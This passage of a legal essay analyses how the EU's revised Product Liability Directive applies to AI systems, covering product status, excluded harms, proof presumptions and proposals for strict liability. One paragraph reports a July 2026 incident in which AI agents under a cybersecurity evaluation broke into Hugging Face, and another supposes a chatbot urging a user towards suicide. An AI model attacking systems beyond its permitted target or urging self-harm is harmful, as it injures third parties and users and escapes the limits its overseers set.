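A companion chatbot is clearly a product by these criteria. The user chooses it, decides when to talk to it, types the messages and reads the replies. If the chatbot urges the user towards suicide and the user attempts it, the provider may be liable as a manufacturer. The claimant would still have to address the user's own act, which came between the chatbot's words and the injury. National law decides how much that act matters.

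The criteria are harder to apply to an agent that works alone for hours. The user chooses the agent and sets the goal, but the agent may then decide when to act, find its own data and finish the job before anyone checks it. Read literally, the last three criteria no longer clearly point to the user, so a provider could argue that it supplies a service. It would be odd if greater autonomy took a system outside the directive. The institute would probably reject this result, since it regards a self-driving car sold to a private owner as a product.

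Even if the provider supplies a service, the institute sees another way to hold it liable. In *Veedfald*, a case the Court of Justice decided in 2001, one Danish hospital made a defective fluid for use in a patient's treatment at another hospital under the same local authority. The Court held that the authority had put the fluid into circulation, even though it never sold the fluid. Under the new directive, a company that makes a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. On this reasoning, a social media company that builds a defective algorithm for selecting posts could be liable for the algorithm, even if the platform is a service.

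The argument wouldn't apply to a company that bought its algorithm from someone else. In 2011, the Court found that a hospital was not liable as a producer for a faulty heated mattress made by another firm. The institute also concedes that the Court might refuse to extend *Veedfald* to software closely interwoven with a service. A ranking algorithm is harder to separate from a social network than a bottled fluid is from an operation.

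Information is another exclusion. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had printed wrong health advice, and the Court held that the advice was not a product. Wagner thinks the new directive leaves this unchanged, and he applies the ruling to a smartphone app that gives wrong advice about which mushrooms are edible. The institute, by contrast, considers a platform liable as the manufacturer of its AI system when the system's own function causes the injury. A platform that merely displays a user's recipe for a horseradish poultice with the wrong application time isn't liable for the recipe, but it is liable if its AI writes the wrong recipe. It is also liable if the AI has several versions of a recipe to choose from and shows only the dangerous one because of a flaw in its training.

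Wagner and the institute may disagree less than they appear to, because Wagner doesn't specify how the mushroom app arrives at its advice. If it reproduces a field guide, the institute would presumably exclude it too. If it identifies mushrooms from photographs, it closely resembles the skin cancer app that the institute calls a product. The institute's line is more sensible for modern AI, because almost all a chatbot produces is information, and Wagner's exclusion, read broadly, would remove most of that from the directive. But Recital 13 excludes information without distinguishing between text written by people and text generated by software, so a defendant could rely on it.

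### Harms the directive leaves out

Article 6 allows compensation only for death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm but not ordinary distress. Only human beings can claim, though an insurer that has compensated a victim may take over the victim's claim.

The exclusion of business property doesn't cover mixed-use property, and the manufacturer has to prove that the use was purely professional. The rule is stricter for data, where any professional use rules out a claim. Damage to the defective product itself is also excluded, so if a car's own driving software steers it into a wall, the injured owner can claim for a broken arm and a ruined laptop but not for the car.

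Wagner expects the directive's protection of data to have little practical effect. An owner with a backup loses hardly anything, and if a family's only wedding photographs disappear, the loss is mostly sentimental, which he treats as outside the directive. But Article 6(2) includes non-material loss where national law compensates it, so coverage will differ between countries. According to the European Law Institute, copying or leaking private data isn't covered.

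The directive does not cover pure economic loss, which is probably its largest gap for AI. The institute's example is flawed investment software that loses its user's savings, and the same would apply to an agent that spends its owner's money on the wrong things. Discrimination is usually not covered either. Hacker complained in 2023 that AI systems for recruitment, credit scoring and insurance pricing, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, mostly cause direct financial losses, so liability law would fail in the applications that worried legislators most. He assumed that these victims could at least use the proposed AI Liability Directive, but the Commission has since withdrawn it, so they have to rely on other laws.

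An incident in July 2026 illustrates how much the list excludes. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wagner, Hacker and the institute wrote the works discussed here before the break-in, so how the directive would apply to it is an inference from the directive's text, not their view.

The directive can't apply to the incident, which happened before December 2026. If the same thing happened in 2027, a claimant would first have to show that OpenAI had marketed the agents or put them into service. An internal test outside the EU would probably not be enough, because a product is put into service when it is first used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

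If a court accepted that condition, the agents' independence would not be much of an obstacle, since OpenAI controlled the software and could foresee in general terms that agents in a hacking test might attack the wrong target. But Hugging Face is a company, so it could not claim the cost of investigating the attack, repairing its systems or losing customers. A private user might have a claim under the directive if the agents had destroyed or corrupted the files of a hobby project, but not if they had only copied the files or if the user also needed them for work.

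## Is liability under the directive strict, and should AI face a stricter rule?

Wagner considers the directive's regime a hybrid of strict and fault-based liability. Recital 2 calls "liability without fault" the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology, and several later recitals use similar language, but Wagner thinks scholars and courts have to classify a liability rule by what it requires, whatever legislators call it.

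Liability under the directive is strict for a flaw in a single unit, because the manufacturer pays even if no amount of care would have caught it. It is also strict for importers and, under certain conditions, for sellers and online platforms, which can be liable for a defect they did nothing to cause. But Wagner thinks courts must weigh costs and benefits for defects in design or warnings, much as they do when deciding whether someone was negligent.

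Hacker makes the stronger claim that strict liability is a fiction in these cases. He argues that a court that finds a design defective also finds that the manufacturer fell short of a standard of conduct by choosing that design when a better one was available. He expects most AI cases to concern design, so in his view most victims would in effect have to prove fault, though not a careless state of mind.

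Taschner, the official behind the 1985 directive, insisted for decades that its liability was strict. One of his arguments was that flaws in individual units were the main kind of defect, at least in Europe. Wagner replies that quality control has made such flaws rare, and that the resulting cases are so clear that most settle out of court. The argument is even weaker for AI, because every copy of a model has the same faults.

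A better argument for calling the liability strict, and one Wagner accepts, is that the court examines the product, not its maker's conduct. A developer that followed good practice throughout but still sold an unsafe driving system is liable. It can rely on not having known about the defect only if the development-risk defence applies.

That is a real difference from negligence, but it does little to solve the claimant's main problem. She must still show that the design was not safe enough, and the manufacturer has most of the evidence. Hacker concludes that she needs the same help with proof as someone who sues for negligence. Articles 9 and 10 of the directive provide some of that help.

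### Proving a defect after one accident

Suppose a driverless loader on a building site reverses through a gap in the fence at dusk and breaks a passing woman's leg. Its software misclassified her as a heap of sand because its developers had trained it on very few images of people in poor light, but she doesn't know this. Under Article 10(1), she has to prove her damage, a defect, and the causal link between them, and only the damage is easy to prove.

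She can begin with Article 9. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as training records and the loader's logs. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, thought the almost identical mechanism in the 2022 proposal struck the right balance. A court can, for instance, restrict sensitive material to judges, experts and lawyers who are bound to secrecy. He saw little risk of American-style fishing for evidence, because claimants must first show that their claim is plausible and the losing side in Europe usually pays the costs.

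Hacker worried more about the claimants. Discrimination law already has a similar threshold, and victims often can't gather enough evidence to meet it. He would require only evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement, unless the claimant is a competitor who might be after trade secrets. The woman hit by the loader would probably meet either standard, because witnesses saw the machine run into her, but a patient who only suspects that a diagnostic program delayed her treatment would find it harder.

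Hacker also pointed out that a manufacturer can disclose only the records it has, so he wanted the disclosure duty to cover records it was legally required to keep. A manufacturer might also hand over masses of inconclusive data that only an expert can interpret. Article 9(6) of the adopted directive partly deals with this by letting courts require evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate. The claimant may still need an expert to judge whether the training data were good enough.

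The next step is the presumption of defect in Article 10(2). Any one of three conditions is enough:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances

If the AI Act's rules on representative training data apply to the loader, an expert could look for a breach in the disclosed records. Hacker thinks a breach should be enough to establish a defect. Proving an obvious malfunction would be cheaper. The Commission's example was an exploding glass bottle, and Hacker considers misclassification equally obvious, which would cover a loader that mistakes a woman for a heap of sand. Errors are harder to show when a system produces a score, because there is often no correct score to compare it with.

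Wagner reads the malfunction condition as aimed at products that don't behave as their software directs. That would cover a loader that keeps moving after its software commands it to stop. It is less clear whether the condition covers a model that ran as trained but misjudged the scene. If courts apply the system-wide test, one misjudgement also proves little about the design. The claimant might therefore get her presumption, and the manufacturer could then try to rebut it with accident statistics from all its loaders.

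She also needs to prove causation. Even with better training data, the loader might have failed to recognise her, since no model is always right. Article 10(3) presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, as it is when a machine that fails to recognise people runs someone over. Hacker argues that a presumed defect must be enough to trigger this presumption, because otherwise the rule would not help the people who most need it. He notes that Spindler read the same wording in the proposal more narrowly. He also argues that a manufacturer should not be able to rebut the presumption by saying that every model makes mistakes.

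Article 10(4) is the fallback for a claimant who still faces excessive difficulties in proving her case despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that what she wants it to presume is likely. According to the directive's preamble, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that her difficulties are excessive.

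Wagner expected this rule to be controversial and suggested dropping it. He questioned why anyone should think a defect likely if the manufacturer has disclosed everything and there was no malfunction or breach of a safety rule. With AI there can be a good reason. For example, the loaders may have a poor accident record and unbalanced training data, even though no expert can trace this accident to either. The legislators kept the rule but removed a requirement that the product had "contributed" to the damage. Wagner had found that requirement confusing because contribution already seems to mean causation.

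Hacker expected the presumptions to work where the AI system's error is obvious. In other cases, claimants would need expensive experts, so he wanted them to have better access to litigation funding. The changes in the final text reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

### When a person makes the final decision

The case is harder if the loader has a driver. Suppose its screen wrongly shows that the area behind is clear, and the driver reverses without looking. The European Law Institute warns that causation can be an obstacle when software only prompted a person to make the harmful decision. Courts resolve this question under national law.

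The presumption of causation in the Commission's draft AI Liability Directive was not meant to cover cases where a person acts on an AI system's advice, because the Commission assumed these were no harder to prove than cases without AI. Hacker disagreed because people may follow a machine's advice too readily, though researchers dispute how strong this tendency is. A company could also have an employee approve every output merely to avoid the presumption.

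The Product Liability Directive has no such exclusion. The woman could argue that a driver will naturally reverse when the screen shows a clear path, so her injury is typical of the defect and Article 10(3) applies. This is a good argument when the product is a simple warning system, but it would be weaker for a diagnostic program whose suggestion a doctor is supposed to check against the scan.

### Should manufacturers pay even without a defect?

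If the loader was as safe as the law requires, the woman gets nothing under the directive. Mayrhofer, a researcher at the University of Munich, objects to this result in *Product Liability in the Age of AI*, written while the 2022 proposal was still under negotiation. Mayrhofer imagines a self-driving car that meets every written standard, causes fewer accidents than human drivers or rival systems, and could not reasonably be any safer, but still injures a pedestrian. The manufacturer and most consumers benefit from the technology, while the pedestrian bears the loss. In Germany, the pedestrian could claim against the car's keeper, who is strictly liable under road traffic law, but someone injured by an autonomous machine on a building site may have no such claim.

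Mayrhofer would therefore add truly strict liability for particularly dangerous products, whether or not they use AI. Courts would decide which products qualify. Mayrhofer thinks this is easier than deciding whether a product is defective, since a judge would look at the remaining danger without having to work out what other designs were possible. A smart greenhouse that occasionally kills plants would not qualify. A fixed list of dangerous products would be more predictable but could soon be out of date.

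Hacker also wants truly strict liability, but would limit it to high-risk AI systems that should cause no harm when they work correctly. He calls these "illegitimate-harm models" and gives autonomous vehicles and medical AI as examples. A victim would have to prove only that the system caused the damage. Both manufacturers and professional users would be liable, usually with an exception for events beyond anyone's control. Hacker cites Christiane Wendehorst and the law professor Herbert Zech as earlier supporters of strict liability for AI producers.

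The same rule would make no sense for a recruitment system, which has to reject some applicants even if it works perfectly. Hacker calls such systems, along with those for credit scoring and insurance pricing, "legitimate-harm models". He defines them as systems where a considerable share of outputs, perhaps more than 20%, would harm someone even if every prediction were correct. Courts would presume that such a system was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that its training data were sound and that the system did not discriminate.

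| Rule | What the victim must prove | How the defendant can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | Damage, breach of duty, causation | It took reasonable care |
| The directive | Damage, defect, causation, with help from Articles 9 and 10 | The presumption is wrong, or a defence applies |
| Hacker's rule for systems that rank or reject people | Damage | The system worked properly or did not cause the damage |
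| Truly strict liability | Damage, causation | The cause was beyond anyone's control |

Hacker gives three reasons for truly strict liability. Courts would avoid costly and error-prone inquiries into complex technology. Those who profit from a product would also bear its costs. Finally, strict liability affects how much people use a risky product, as well as how carefully companies design it.

Under truly strict liability, the manufacturer of the self-driving fleet in the earlier example would pay €200 million a year for its 100 accidents. It would adopt a redesign only if the redesign cost less than the accidents it prevented, which is also what a correctly applied risk-utility test requires. But under that test, a manufacturer that has taken every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that remain, however many cars it sells. Under truly strict liability, it pays for all of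 them and raises its prices, so people buy fewer cars or use them less.

In 2022, Wagner rejected removing the defect requirement for AI, though he thought it worth considering for a future world dominated by AI. Mass harm from AI still seemed distant to him, and he expected autonomous systems to reduce accidents in many sectors. He also found it hard to justify a stricter rule for AI than for conventional products, and he thought abolishing the defect requirement for all products was unrealistic. Unlike his prediction about mass harm, his objection to unequal treatment doesn't depend on the technology of the time.

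The objection is weaker for cars than for medicine. Where keepers are strictly liable, as in Germany, owners of ordinary cars already pay for accidents through insurance. A doctor is generally liable only for carelessness. The maker of a diagnostic program would have to pay for every tumour the program missed that a doctor would have caught, even if it missed far fewer tumours overall. Hospitals might then prefer the less accurate doctor because the program costs too much.

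To limit such effects, Hacker proposes caps on liability and subsidised insurance for small companies. These companies would face only the presumptions during a product's first three years on the market. Developers of general-purpose models would be strictly liable only when someone uses their model in a high-risk application. These limits would make the rule more affordable but weaken the argument for it, because a company wouldn't bear the cost of any harm above the cap.

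### Should operators pay as well?

The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have made operators strictly liable for high-risk AI systems, including autonomous vehicles, and presumed fault for other systems. It covered both "frontend operators," who controlled a system and benefited from its use, and "backend operators," who were roughly manufacturers that kept supplying data and services after sale. Existing product liability law would have taken priority for backend operators, but scholars disagreed about whether a victim could still use the new rules against them.

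In 2017, the Parliament suggested making autonomous systems legal persons that could be liable themselves. Wagner dismissed this as science fiction for the time being. A system without money can't compensate anyone, and if the law required it to have capital or insurance, manufacturers and operators would have to provide the funds. Victims would bear any loss above that amount.

Wagner also opposes strict operator liability, because he wants liability to follow control, which users have largely lost. He compares someone in a self-driving car to a passenger on a bus, whom nobody would hold liable for the driver's mistakes. Users can still reduce the risk by using the system less, but Wagner thinks manufacturers who are liable for accidents can encourage that by charging heavier users more, as car insurers already do.

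This works only if the manufacturer can measure what makes a particular use risky. It can easily charge for each hour a loader runs, but the building firm decides whether to run it beside a busy footpath at dusk. Likewise, a company decides whether to give an AI agent access to its customer accounts. Including professional users, as Hacker does, is easier to defend in these cases because they choose both how much to use the system and where. Including private passengers would be harder to defend, and Hacker would hold consumers liable only for their own fault.

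Mayrhofer agrees with Wagner that the manufacturer should normally bear the cost, but worries that victims may not be able to collect compensation. A pedestrian injured by a building firm's loader can easily identify the firm, but the loader's manufacturer may be unknown or on another continent. Mayrhofer would require commercial users to take reasonable steps to make sure victims can enforce their claims against the manufacturer. A firm that failed to do so would have to pay the manufacturer's debt, much like a guarantor, and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

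Under the directive, member states can't introduce a stricter rule for defective products, but they can keep or create liability on grounds other than a defect, such as operating a dangerous machine. France and Germany both make vehicle keepers strictly liable, and Germany confirmed in 2021 that its rule includes autonomous cars. Protection therefore depends on the country and the type of machine.

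### The failed AI Liability Directive

The Commission's draft AI Liability Directive did much less than the Parliament had wanted. It covered users as well as manufacturers, but it only helped claimants with evidence and created no new liability. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's breach of duty had influenced the system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

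Hacker called the two 2022 proposals a half-hearted approach, though he considered their new presumptions an important step forward. He found a serious flaw in the presumption of causation. A user's main duty is to oversee the system, which often means checking an output after it has been produced. A careless user could therefore rebut the presumption by pointing out that the system would have produced the same output even with proper oversight. Hacker wanted the EU to replace both proposals with a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state.

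Wagner doubted that the second directive was needed. He thought it would play no role for injuries caused by manufacturers, because the new product liability rules already offered the same help. He expected it to matter mainly for business property, violations of personality rights such as privacy and dignity, and some pure economic loss. He also feared that it would bring back strict operator liability, since it required the Commission to reconsider that idea after five years. In 2024, he still found it difficult to see any urgent need for it.

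The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal matters little to someone with a broken leg, but more to the victim in one of Hacker's examples. A bank's face recognition system, trained on images of which only a quarter showed women, wrongly identifies a customer as a robber. The bank freezes her accounts, so she can't pay her bills and loses her home.

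Hacker used this example to test both proposals. The woman's losses are purely financial, so the Product Liability Directive would not cover them. The AI Liability Directive might have helped her obtain the training records and link them to the mistake. She now has to rely on national law, and European legal systems differ widely on whether she can recover such losses.
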